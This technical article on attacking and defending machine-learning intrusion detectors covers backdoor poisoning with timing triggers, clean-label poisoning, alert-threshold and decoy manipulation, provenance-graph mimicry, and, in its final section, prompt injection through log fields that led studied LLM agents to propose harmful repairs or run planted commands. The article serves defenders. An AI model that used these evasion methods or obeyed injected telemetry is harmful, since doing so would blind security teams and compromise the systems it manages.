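Even when every test flow carried the trigger, overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, because only about 2 per cent of the flows were malicious. The team therefore needs to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack records that the detector would normally flag but classifies as benign once they carry the trigger. To measure it, the team needs to know the trigger or have a good guess at it.

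### 130 flows out of 13 million

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* that poisoning 0.001 per cent of the training data can implant a working backdoor. They trained a neural network on 80 per cent of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated attacks and ordinary traffic. The full dataset has 16,232,943 flows, according to *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), so they trained on about 13 million flows and 0.001 per cent of those is about 130. The exact number is probably a little lower because the researchers also removed invalid records.

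The table gives their results for brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries many passwords.

| Share of training data poisoned | Approximate number of flows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 100% |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 100% |

At the headline figure of 0.001 per cent, the detector would still flag most of the flows in a brute-force attack. On average across four kinds of attack, the backdoor worked better when the trigger was in a timing feature. The most effective features were the total time between packets in either direction and the longest gap between packets in a flow, which came close to complete success at the smallest poisoning levels. Packet-rate triggers needed more poisoned data, although one that combined two packet rates was also highly reliable at the lowest levels tested.

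Ariffin et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, explain that timing suits an attacker because someone who controls the sending program can pace its packets to produce the trigger without changing the amount of data or the packet headers. But Spelter and colleagues manipulated individual features in a dataset. On a real network, longer gaps between packets would also lengthen the flow and lower its packet rate, so the trigger would be less isolated than in the experiment.

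The dataset is another reason for caution. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists user-reported errors in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a related dataset, including wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and bad labels. Other researchers have published corrected versions, and repeating the experiment on one would show whether timing is still the best carrier.

These numbers are far below those needed to shift a mean toward an intrusion. In the example company, a month of telemetry contains about 30 million records, and 0.001 per cent of that is 300, which one laptop sends in about seven hours. Capping each host's contribution can't prevent such an attack, because even with a cap the 20 compromised hosts supply 2 per cent of the data, 2,000 times the share needed.

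### Planting a trigger without changing labels

To backdoor a classifier, the attacker also needs the poisoned records to be labeled "benign", and Spelter and colleagues don't say how their attacker arranges this. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) had already described a way to do it without tampering with the labels, known as a clean-label attack. Security companies often train malware classifiers on files from shared sources such as VirusTotal. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them. The antivirus programs there correctly label them harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless files.

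When the team poisoned 6,000 files, or 1 per cent, of a training set of 600,000 Windows programs, the most effective trigger cut detection of malware carrying it to below 3 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 per cent on average. The trigger used only eight of the classifier's 2,351 features, but the attacker in this test could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. When the researchers limited the trigger to the 17 features their tool could alter in real programs, the classifier still detected about 56 per cent of the malware carrying it.

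An isolation forest, used as a filter and restricted to the 32 most important features, found all 6,000 poisoned files but also discarded about 11,000 harmless ones. It found only 204 when the attacker chose a combination of values already common in harmless software. That better-hidden trigger was also much weaker, since the classifier caught 83 per cent of the malware carrying it even without a filter.

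Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, applied the clean-label method to network traffic. The attacker could only add connections, and the trigger combined eight features. On traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), the attack succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time with 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned, and 95 per cent of the time with 1 per cent poisoned. Spelter and colleagues needed far less poison, but the datasets, models and attackers differ too much to attribute the difference to any one cause.

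### Changing one feature at a time

Spelter and colleagues also propose a way to find the trigger in a finished detector:

1. Take a sample of attack records that the detector doesn't classify as benign.
2. Change one feature in all of them and leave the others alone. Try adding a fixed amount, setting the feature to a fixed value, and replacing it with values from benign records.
3. Measure the share of attack records that the detector now classifies as benign.
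4. Find the smallest change that reaches a chosen success rate, such as 80 per cent.
5. Repeat this for every feature.

The results are hard to interpret without a comparison, because clean detectors also react strongly to some features. In one test, the researchers had poisoned the rate of return packets. Changing any of four unpoisoned timing features by 0.48 to 0.93 units made the detector label at least 80 per cent of attack records benign. The poisoned feature had to change by 4 units to have the same effect, so it ranked 21st.

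They therefore run the same search on a reference model with the same architecture. This is a new model, separate from the frozen reference used to check weekly updates, and it learns to reproduce normal behaviour from a small set of trusted records. If those records don't contain the trigger, the model has no examples from which to learn the hidden rule.

For each feature, the method compares the two models in two ways. One is the difference between the smallest changes that fool them, and the other is the difference between their highest attack success rates. Dividing each difference by the largest one found for any feature gives two numbers between 0 and 1, here called d and s. The feature's score is

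(d + s + √(d² + s²)) / 3

Suppose the team suspects flow duration. In the study's test with that feature poisoned, the smallest effective change differed by 5.80 units between the models. This was the largest difference for any feature, so d = 1. The success rates differed by 0.1625, and the largest difference for any feature was 0.185, so s = 0.1625/0.185 = 0.88. The score is (1 + 0.88 + 1.33)/3 = 1.07.

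| Poisoned feature | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | Flow duration (1.070) | Shortest active period (0.667) | Variation in packet gaps (0.527) |
| Total time between return packets | Rate of return packets (0.914) | Total time between return packets (0.889) | Longest gap between return packets (0.667) |

The method also put the poisoned feature first, with a score of 0.986, in the test where the simpler search had ranked it 21st.

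According to the paper, the poisoned feature consistently scores well above all the others, but in the second row another feature scores higher. A team that investigated only the top feature would have examined the wrong one. The two leading features both describe the timing of return traffic, which may be why they moved together. Investigating several high-scoring features, especially related ones, makes sense.

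A high feature score doesn't show that a detector has a backdoor. Because the method divides by the largest difference, some feature always has d = 1 unless the two models are identical on that measure. That feature's score is then at least (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.667, even in a clean detector. Spelter and colleagues don't report a ranking for a clean detector, so their results give no false-alarm rate. A team could estimate one by training several detectors on trusted data, comparing each with its own reference model, and recording how large the differences usually are before division.

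In the flow-duration test, the success rates against the poisoned detector and the reference model also differed by only about 16 percentage points. If changing flow duration fooled the poisoned detector nearly every time, a change to the same feature could fool the reference model about five times in six, so an attacker could evade detection without planting a backdoor.

Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, had used a simpler search without a reference model. They set one feature to the same value in every record, calculated the detector's average verdict, and plotted how that average changed as they varied the value. The plot dropped sharply at their trigger, a slight variation in TTL within a flow. The method also showed that the detector relied on the average TTL, but only because attack and normal traffic in the dataset happened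 to have different values.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans. Their report covers a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Natural trojans often caused false positives in that programme. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts too, so a security team should fix any it finds before release, even if there is no sign of poisoning.

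### Removing the records or pruning the network

Once the team has identified a likely trigger, it can delete or correct the training records that carry it and train a new detector. Spelter and colleagues describe this repair but report no results for it. The repair depends on finding nearly all the poisoned records. If an attacker planted 260 flows and the team removed half of them, the trigger could still succeed around 28 per cent of the time, judging by the brute-force results.

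The other repair, pruning, disables neurons in the network. To choose them, the team runs records with and without the suspected trigger through the network and finds the neurons whose activity differs most. It disables these neurons, starting with those that contribute most to the attack's success, until the attack's success rate falls below a chosen limit. It then trains the network a little further on clean records to restore lost accuracy. Researchers call the combination fine-pruning.

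In the brute-force tests, fine-pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 1 and 3 per cent at four of the five poisoning levels. At the fifth, 0.005 per cent, the rate was still 26 per cent. Spelter and colleagues note that this was the lowest level at which the backdoor always worked before pruning, but they don't explain why pruning was less effective there. A repair that works on a strong backdoor may not work on a slightly weaker one, so a team has to measure the result each time.

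Bachl and colleagues had much less success with pruning. They disabled the neurons that clean records used least, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. This left the backdoor intact and eventually harmed ordinary detection, because most neurons served both. Further training on clean data took more effort than training a new network and weakened the backdoor only a little. Combining the two methods wasn't reliable either.

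Much of the difference probably comes from knowing the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues first identified the TTL feature, then removed only the connections through which it activated the backdoor. Detection of malicious flows carrying the trigger rose from 5.19 to 90.91 per cent, while detection of ordinary malicious flows fell only from 91.34 to 90.91 per cent. The method also worked on a trigger with two features, and neither repair required retraining.

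To find the feature, they grouped records by how much each feature contributed to a "benign" verdict. This doesn't require trusted data, only enough records containing the trigger. They had poisoned 1 per cent of their data, and a group of 130 flows among 13 million would be much easier to miss.

If the team still has the training data, removing the suspect records and retraining from scratch is probably better than pruning, which leaves parts of the poisoned network in use. Pruning is mainly useful when the data are unavailable, such as when a supplier provides only the finished model. In either case, the team should run the whole search again on the repaired detector. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may still contain part of it.

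### Triggers the search can miss

The search by Spelter and colleagues changes one feature at a time. If a trigger works only when eight features have particular values, changing any one of them may have little effect. Testing every combination is impractical, because 80 features form 3,160 pairs but about 29 billion sets of eight. Spelter and colleagues also planted triggers with two features, but they report rankings only for triggers with one.

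If an attacker has also poisoned the reference model's trusted records, both models may learn the hidden rule, and the difference between them will disappear. The trusted records also have to represent the company's normal traffic. Otherwise, a feature may stand out only because the records contain too few examples of it.

All the results come from one dataset and one type of neural network, and the researchers planted the triggers themselves. None of their attackers tried to avoid this search. In the TrojAI programme, the best method the organisers tried on poisoned Android malware classifiers scored 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.62 against the triggers designed to blend in best.

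There may also be no general solution. Høyheim and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022), for the argument that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors.

A team can rely less on finding the trigger if it uses partition voting and keeps each host in a fixed group. Then 130 poisoned flows from one laptop can change at most one of the 50 votes.

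### Replaying 300 known attacks

The team also needs to check that the new detector catches known attacks. The team can run 300 of these on a test network with the same sensors, collector and feature software as the real network. This also tests steps that a file of prepared features would skip.

Suppose the detector catches all 300. If its true miss rate for such attacks is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives

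p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the detector catches all 300 attacks in the test, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 per cent. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. When there are no misses, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attacks, so the team would need about 3,000 attacks without a miss to bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the 300 attacks are independent and represent the attacks the team's claim covers. If they consist of 30 techniques, each replayed ten times with small variations, the ten versions of a technique may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case the test contains only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 9.5 per cent. The team should vary the techniques, tools and types of host, and keep the test attacks out of the training data.

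Even a perfect result gives no information about an unknown trigger, because none of the 300 attacks carries it, except by chance. Suppose the team thinks before the test that there is a 5 per cent chance the detector has a backdoor. If a backdoored detector catches ordinary attacks as well as a clean one does, it is equally likely to pass, so the chance is still 5 per cent after the test. Ten times as many replays would lower the upper bound on the miss rate for known attacks but leave this probability unchanged.

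The team can also add suspected triggers to the replays. If the search suggests that the trigger is the time between packets, the team can replay the 300 attacks with the suspicious timing. If the detector catches all of them, the upper bound of about 1 per cent also applies to attacks with that timing, subject to the same assumptions. The bound doesn't apply to a different delay or to a trigger that combines timing with packet size.

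### What the team can claim at release

A release decision should list the techniques the team replayed, the number of misses and the resulting upper bound on the miss rate. It should also list the features and ranges searched, the source of the trusted records and any strong reaction the team couldn't explain. The team can then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detector catches at least about 99 per cent of attacks like those replayed. It can also report that its search found no trigger of the kinds tested, though the detector could still have a backdoor.

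An unexplained reaction is a reason to delay the release, particularly if a small change to one feature makes many attacks look benign and the reference model doesn't react the same way. The previous detector can stay in service in the meantime, but if it was trained on the same records, the team should run the search on it too.

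## Keeping anomaly scores and thresholds from being manipulated

A detector that passes its release tests still only gives each record a score. Other software sets the threshold, puts scores from different sources on one scale, and ranks the alerts for analysts. These steps often use recent scores from every host, including compromised ones. An attacker can therefore hide an intrusion without changing it or the model, sometimes by sending other records that score as high as possible.

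### A threshold inside the attacker's own scores

Teams often set the threshold at a percentile of recent scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile has 1 per cent of those scores above it, so the team knows roughly how many alerts to expect. For example, if 10,000 normal scores run from 0 to 50 and their 99th percentile is 30, an intrusion that scores 60 raises an alert.

The attacker now adds 200 records that score between 900 and 1,000. The top 1 per cent of the 10,200 scores is 102 records, all of them the attacker's. This raises the threshold above 900, so the detector misses the intrusion at 60, even though the intrusion scores higher than every normal record.

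An attacker can control this threshold by supplying more than 1 per cent of the scores, which here takes 102 records. Fifty records would move the threshold only to the 99.5th percentile of the normal scores. At the example company, if all hosts contribute equally, 20 compromised hosts supply 2 per cent of the scores, which is enough to control a threshold at the 99th percentile but not one at the 95th. But a threshold at the 95th percentile would raise 50,000 alerts a day.

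Some research detectors set their alarm threshold at the highest score from a validation period, when the data is assumed to be harmless, so a single extreme item can determine the threshold. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, September 2026), an audit of such detectors, shows that this rule is unreliable even without an attacker. If new harmless items resemble the N validation items, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding the maximum. For one detector with 281,585 items to score, that predicts about 2.5 false alarms after validation on 111,331 items and about 562 after validation on 500. The audit found 2 false alarms with the full validation set and a median of 464 with random samples of 500.

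The team can instead calculate the threshold from trusted records and keep it fixed until the next reviewed update. If it has too few trusted records, it can set the threshold at the median score plus a multiple of the median absolute deviation (MAD). For example, if the median is 10 and the MAD is 4, a threshold five MADs above the median is 30. The attacker's 200 records move the median only from the 50th to the 51st percentile of the normal scores, so the threshold barely changes.

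A borderline intrusion could still score below the threshold, and neither method limits the number of alerts. All 200 hostile records now trigger alerts, whereas the percentile threshold would have kept the total at 102.

### One report of 5,000

Detectors produce scores on different scales, so software often divides each score by that detector's largest recent score before combining them. If the largest is 50, an intrusion's score of 40 becomes 0.8, which is above an alert threshold of 0.7. If one compromised host then sends a record that scores 5,000, the same 40 becomes 0.008 and no longer triggers an alert. The record also hides intrusions on every other host whose scores are divided by the same maximum.

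A fixed scale prevents this. The team divides each score by 50 and caps the result at 1, so the score of 40 stays at 0.8. It has to recalculate the scale after retraining, because the new model may produce scores in a different range. Alternatively, the team can subtract the median from each score and divide by the MAD. With the same median of 10 and MAD of 4, a score of 40 becomes 7.5, and a single reported score of 5,000 hardly changes that result.

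The team can also compare each host with its own past scores, so that an extreme report distorts only the scale of the host that sent it. But after a takeover, the attacker can generate all of that host's new history. If the baseline covers 60 days, a little over 30 days of noisy activity can control its median. Suppose this raises the laptop's median from 10 to 30 and its MAD from 4 to 10. A score of 40 is then scaled to 1 instead of 7.5.

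To limit this, the team can also compare the laptop with similar hosts and use the higher of the two results. In a group of 50 laptops from the accounts department, the attacker would need to compromise about 25 to control the median. Using the higher result causes more false alarms, and some servers have no similar hosts.

### Sixty decoys for 50 places

Suppose analysts can investigate 50 alerts a day and take the highest scores first. An alert from a real intrusion would normally rank 30th, so they would investigate it. If the attacker triggers 60 decoy alerts with higher scores, the real alert drops to 90th and nobody investigates it that day.

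A quota for each host limits how many places in the alert list the attacker can take. If each host gets one place and 19 compromised hosts produce decoys, the real alert from a twentieth host drops only to 49th (assuming the 29 ordinary alerts above it come from different hosts). With two places per host, the decoys could take 38 places and push the real alert to 68th. When a host reaches the top of the list, the analyst should look at all its alerts, because a decoy could use up the quota of the host where the real intrusion is taking place and keep the real alert off the list.

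The attacker can get around the quota by compromising more hosts, or by sending suspicious traffic to 60 honest servers so that the alerts are attributed to those servers. To counter this, the team can reserve ten of the 50 places for hosts chosen at random from those below the cut. If 260 such hosts have alerts, each has a 3.8 per cent chance of being chosen on a given day, and about a 69 per cent chance of being chosen at least once in 30 days. The team should draw hosts rather than individual alerts, because an attacker could generate thousands of low-scoring alerts to make the important ones less likely to be drawn. However, a month is far too long to wait to detect ransomware, and the reserved places leave only 40 for the highest scores.

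Decoys are also risky for the attacker, because an analyst who investigates one may discover that the host is compromised. A sudden jump in the number of high-scoring alerts deserves its own investigation.

Moon and colleagues show that an alert limit can hide an attack even without decoys. They replayed logs from exercises run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which professional testers attacked monitored computers. On one log, THEIA, a limit of ten alerts in any 24 hours discarded both alerts on items labelled as part of an attack, because earlier alerts had filled the limit. A limit of 20 kept both. On another log, CADETS, a limit of ten kept alerts from both attacks, while a policy with a limit of five missed both attacks. Discarding alerts over the limit, as the replay did, favours an attacker whose decoys arrive first, so a team should queue the excess alerts instead.

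Decoys may also be easy to produce. Moon and colleagues added 5,000 events to each of two attacks in an older THEIA log, without using the detector's scores. The average number of false alarms rose from 36 to 3,447.

### Scoring a graph of events

An attacker can also lower the intrusion's own score by surrounding it with ordinary activity. This has worked against detectors that analyse provenance graphs, which record how processes (running programs), files and network sockets on a host affect one another. Each of these is a node in the graph, and each event, such as a process reading a file, is an edge (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, *PIDSMAKER*, 2026).

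On the accounts laptop, the graph would connect the malicious document to the word processor that opened it, the command shell that the word processor started, and any files the shell then read. These connections can make an intrusion easier to recognise than it would be from separate records. Some detectors learn to predict parts of the graph, such as the type of an event, and use the prediction error as the anomaly score. Others convert the whole graph into a list of numbers and measure how far that list is from the lists for normal activity.

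But an attacker who controls a process can add to the graph. Suppose a detector averages the scores of all events in a graph, and an intrusion consists of 280 events that score 10 each. The average is 10. If the attacker adds 2,800 ordinary events that score 1 each, the average falls to

(280 × 10 + 2,800 × 1) / 3,080 ≈ 1.8

With a threshold of 2, the detector no longer raises an alert, even though the intrusion is unchanged and every record of it is accurate.

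### The mimicry attacks of 2023

Hiding an intrusion in this way is called mimicry. Wagner and Soto introduced it in 2002 against detectors that examined system calls. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, tried it on five provenance-graph detectors. Their attacker could add activity only through processes it already controlled, and could not change the attack or the log. All five detectors missed every attack disguised this way.

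The table shows how much they had to add for three of the five. The first dataset contains 100 recordings of one browser attack, and the second is an intrusion from the DARPA exercises.

| Detector | What it compares | Events added, browser attack | Events added, DARPA intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | All small pieces of the graph, equally weighted | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | How often each kind of piece occurs | 40,000 | 80,000 |
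| ProvDetector | The 20 rarest paths through the graph | 9,000 | 10,000 |

StreamSpot and Unicorn summarise the whole graph, so adding ordinary events reduces the attack's share of the summary. The first method used against StreamSpot copied ordinary activity in the order it appeared in the log. Another method, which copied the activity in its usual proportions, needed only 40,000 events.

Counting events would not necessarily expose the attack. In the browser dataset, attack graphs originally averaged about 28,000 events and normal graphs about 295,000, and the additions brought the attack graphs to about the normal size.

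The added activity could still look suspicious because it descends from a compromised process. But Unicorn examines at most three steps at a time, and ProvDetector at most ten. The attacker can start a chain of new processes and place the ordinary activity far enough along it that the detector no longer connects that activity to the compromised process.

ProvDetector examined only the 20 rarest paths to avoid dilution, but this created the same weakness as a daily alert limit. It raised an alert if at least three of those paths lay outside the clusters it had learned. The researchers found a harmless path that was rarer than any in the attack but common enough in training to form a cluster. Adding 18 copies of it left room for only two attack paths, too few to raise an alert.

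The perfect success rate comes from only two different attacks, so it is less general than it sounds. Goyal and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a live machine, using a script that visited ordinary websites. An attacker who didn't know which sites the victim normally visited evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn but had only partial success against ProvDetector.

Many later detectors score each process or file separately, which prevents an attacker from diluting a single score for the whole graph. However, a process's score usually still depends on its neighbours, and the attacker can add some of those neighbours.

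### When one change fools several detectors

Goyal and colleagues also tested the three detectors in the table as a group on the DARPA intrusion. Copying ordinary activity in its usual proportions fooled both StreamSpot and Unicorn because both depend on the overall make-up of the graph, so using them together gave no extra protection against that change. ProvDetector still caught the intrusion. Repeating the rare harmless path fooled only ProvDetector.

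The attacker then had to combine the two changes. Adding the rare paths last failed because they created unusual pieces that StreamSpot and Unicorn detected. Adding them first and then hiding them among ordinary activity got past all three detectors. Using the detectors together made evasion harder only because one change partly undid the other. Using two autoencoders with different sequence lengths also made poisoning harder but did not prevent it.

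Copies of one detector trained from different random starting points are likely to share more weaknesses. Moon and colleagues tested votes among five such copies on two held-out logs. Voting did not improve precision in any of the four tests while still detecting an attack and finding at least as many attacks as the average copy. In their test with added events, false alarms rose to 3,447 even though four of ten copies already had to agree.

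A detector that depends on a process's surroundings may work better alongside one that scores each event separately. Even if an attacker adds thousands of ordinary events, it is still unusual for a word processor to start a command shell. To evade both detectors, the attacker would also have to replace that event with a more common one, which may not be possible for every intrusion.

A team that combines detectors should test them against changes designed to fool all of them at once. For example, suppose testers alter 100 staged intrusions until the first detector misses them all, and the second still catches 70. If the testers can also alter 90 of the 100 so that both detectors miss them, the combination catches only 10 when the attacker knows about both.

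### MirGuard's altered training graphs

Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, propose a detector designed to resist changes to the graph. It works in four steps:

1. It builds a provenance graph from the host's log and records the type of each node and edge.
2. It makes altered copies of the graph by adding or removing nodes and edges, or by swapping features between nodes of the same type. Rules exclude impossible changes, such as a file connecting directly to a network address.
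3. It trains a neural network to give altered copies of the same graph similar lists of numbers, and unrelated graphs different ones. This is called contrastive learning.
4. It groups the results for normal training data into clusters. The anomaly score of a new item is its distance from the nearest cluster centre, divided by the average such distance in training.

They compared MirGuard with three earlier detectors under five kinds of change, each affecting 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the nodes or edges. The next table gives the results at 50 per cent. AUC is the probability that a random attack item scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

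| Change to the graph | ThreaTrace AUC | MAGIC AUC | FLASH AUC | MirGuard AUC | MirGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Structure, during detection | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.972 | 0.887 |
| Features, during detection | 0.871 | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Both, during detection | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.865 | 0.975 | 0.872 |
| Structure, during training | 0.761 | 0.815 | 0.753 | 0.962 | 0.899 |
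| Features, during training | 0.874 | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.981 | 0.951 |

MirGuard did best in every row, with an average F1 of about 0.94 across all 15 attacked settings, but some of the F1 scores printed for the other detectors cannot be right. With structural changes at 50 per cent, ThreaTrace has a precision of 0.307, which would limit its F1 to 0.470 even if it caught every attack, yet the paper gives 0.489. Several of MAGIC's scores have the same problem, so the comparison needs checking.

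The attacks also resembled the alterations MirGuard had trained on, and none was designed to defeat it. MirGuard's rules about impossible connections offer little help against an attacker like the one in the 2023 study, who runs real programs and so produces only possible events.

The last step also gives an attacker a new target, because it divides by the mean training distance. Suppose that mean is 2 and the score threshold is 3. An intrusion at a distance of 9 scores 4.5. If scattered poisoned records at a distance of 200 make up 1 per cent of the training data, the mean rises to 3.98 and the intrusion's score falls to about 2.3, below the threshold. Poisoned records that were close together might get their own cluster, which would reduce this effect. Dividing by the median distance instead would largely prevent it. Sang and colleagues did not test an attack on this step.

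MirGuard assumes that the audit log is intact and leaves its protection to tamper-evident logging systems such as CUSTOS, which also seal records that were false or incomplete when logged. Some of MirGuard's tests don't fit this assumption well because they alter node features. A node's basic feature is its type, and an attacker can't make an intact log record a process as a file.

### How far to trust the published scores

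The high scores in this field depend heavily on what researchers count as a correct alarm. Moon and colleagues examined nine published implementations and ran four, including the three compared with MirGuard.

ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on the CADETS log, but only seven were on items listed in its own labels as part of the attack. Its reported precision was 0.938 because its scoring method counts a labelled item as detected if it is within two steps of a detected one, and ignores false alarms within two steps of a labelled item. The 0.938 is 12,847 detections counted this way out of 13,690. The method therefore counted far more detections than there were alarms.

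The choice of labels matters just as much. ThreaTrace's list has 12,852 attack items in this data, while a stricter list published with another detector, Orthrus, has 46.

| Detector | Alarms on CADETS | Precision by its own method | Alarms on items in the Orthrus list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 994 | 0.938 | 9 |
| FLASH | 19,774 | 0.928 | 20 |
| MAGIC | 13,575 | 0.944 | 8 |

A detector that raises thousands of alarms will have low precision under the Orthrus list, which has only 46 items. The audit doesn't establish which list is right. An alarm on a file next to the attack may also help an analyst, but in the audit's tests on one detector, harmless items that raised no alarm were often just as close to the attack. Sang and colleagues also used ThreaTrace's longer list, so MirGuard's precision of 0.98 on CADETS depends on it.

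Training produces several saved versions of a detector, and the released code for Orthrus and Velox picks the one to report by how well it does on the labeled test data. MAGIC also chooses its threshold from the test results. A company can't make either choice this way, because it doesn't know in advance which records belong to an attack.

To measure the effect, the audit trained 40 copies each of Orthrus and Velox on two logs and scored them from 0 to 1 by how many attacks they found at different levels of precision. Using the last saved version instead of the best one lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33, with the largest drop for Velox on THEIA, from 0.755 to 0.423. This did not change which detector scored higher on each log, so published rankings may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

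Bilot and colleagues had already criticised inconsistent labels, results from single runs, and thresholds that assume an attack is present. Their framework gives researchers common labels and tools, but according to the audit it also uses the test labels to choose which version of a detector to save. When Moon and colleagues stopped choosing versions this way, no detector they ran in the framework scored above 0.02 on either of two datasets recorded by endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. They used the framework's settings, so tuning might improve the results.

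Before relying on a published score, a team should find out how many alarms the detector raised, how many of those flagged attack items, and whether the researchers set the threshold without using the test labels. The team should also train the detector several times on its own data, because five trainings of Velox on one THEIA log produced scores from 0.01 to 1.00.

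## Using language models to read telemetry that an attacker can write

Detectors often raise more alerts than analysts can investigate, so some teams give part of the work to a language model. The model receives an alert and the related log records as text, then writes a summary, a verdict or a proposed repair. A model set up as an agent can also use tools, such as a log search or a command line, to gather more records and sometimes to carry out the repair.

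Most detectors turn records into numbers, but a language model processes the text itself, and outsiders can write some of that text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, attempted user names, domain-name lookups and user agents (the text a browser sends to identify itself) among the fields an attacker can fill in. If someone types a sentence into the user-name box of the company's public login page, the web server records that sentence. The attacker doesn't need an account or a compromised host, and tamper-evident logging doesn't help because the log accurately records what the attacker typed.

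An attacker may write an instruction into the telemetry, and the model may follow it because its real instructions are also text. Researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker may instead write a false explanation of the event, which the model may accept as evidence.

The security company Tenable (2025) demonstrated prompt injection on a commercial product, Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises cloud logs. Its researchers put instructions in a user-agent field, and the assistant followed them when a user asked about the logs. The user could see the instructions only by opening the full log entry. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

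Some defences increase the exposure, including decoys, which are fake resources that security teams set up to attract intruders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that if a decoy accepts files or other input, an attacker can write text there and expect a defender's software to process it.

### False explanations in error messages

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. AIOps means using AI to run IT systems, and the agents in this study diagnosed faults rather than intrusions. It tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents managed a sample social network, online shop and hotel booking system.

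The attacker could only use each application's public interface. An automated tool sent requests that caused errors, and the applications recorded parts of those requests in their telemetry. On the social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the attacker's text. In that text, the attacker gave a plausible cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair. The errors also triggered the alert that started the agent's investigation.

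| Harmful repair | What the attacker gains | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Add a software source that the attacker controls | A way to install any program | 88% |
| Return a service to an old version | A known flaw to exploit | 93% |
| Weaken a security setting | For example, unencrypted traffic to intercept | 88% |

Over 180 trials, the attacks' average success rate was 90 per cent, though the failures listed elsewhere in the paper add up to 20, which would make it 89 per cent. An attack counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, so the rate doesn't measure how often a human reviewer would have approved it. But the agents often added true details, such as the exact version of the web server, which could make the false diagnosis more convincing.

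The attack succeeded least often against the hotel system, at 82 per cent, because the attacker's text could enter its telemetry only through web addresses, and the encoding garbled it. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, but still worked in 84 per cent of the GPT-4.1 trials. It also worked in 11 of 15 trials in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert.

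In the same study, none of ten well-known prompt injection phrasings, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, produced the harmful repair. Pandey and Bhujang also found that such commands never made their model label an attack harmless, whereas false claims of authority did so 68 per cent of the time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) likewise reports that fixed instructions failed and plausible cover stories succeeded. A team that tests its agent only with obvious commands will therefore overestimate how well the agent resists prompt injection.

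### Results with other models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, some newer than those in the AIOps study. Each model investigated 32 cloud log entries and reports five times each, and every one contained a planted command. The test software intercepted the commands the models issued, so none took effect. The table shows how often five of the models issued the attacker's exact command.

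| Model | When allowed to make repairs | When told only to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The choice of model matters, but a low success rate is weak protection when each attempt takes the attacker one web request. At 8.8 per cent per attempt, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never issued the planted command, issued other commands that the test classed as dangerous in 19.4 per cent of trials. Some models issued dangerous commands even without an attacker. Llama did so in 44 per cent of trials on harmless records, some of which described repairs already completed.

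### How AIOpsShield removes outside text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that replaces outsiders' text before the model receives it:

1. Before the team deploys the agent, a program lists the pages and functions that outsiders can reach. The application's developers can add any it misses.
2. The program sends a unique, harmless marker through every input it can change.
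3. It searches the logs, measurements and request traces for the marker. Any field that contains the marker can carry outside text.
4. Software creates a template for each affected type of record, which separates the outside text from the rest. For loosely structured logs, a language model writes the template, and the software tests it on random strings. The researchers recommend that a person check it too.
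5. When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces each outside value with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user name caused 400 errors. Analysts can still read the original records.

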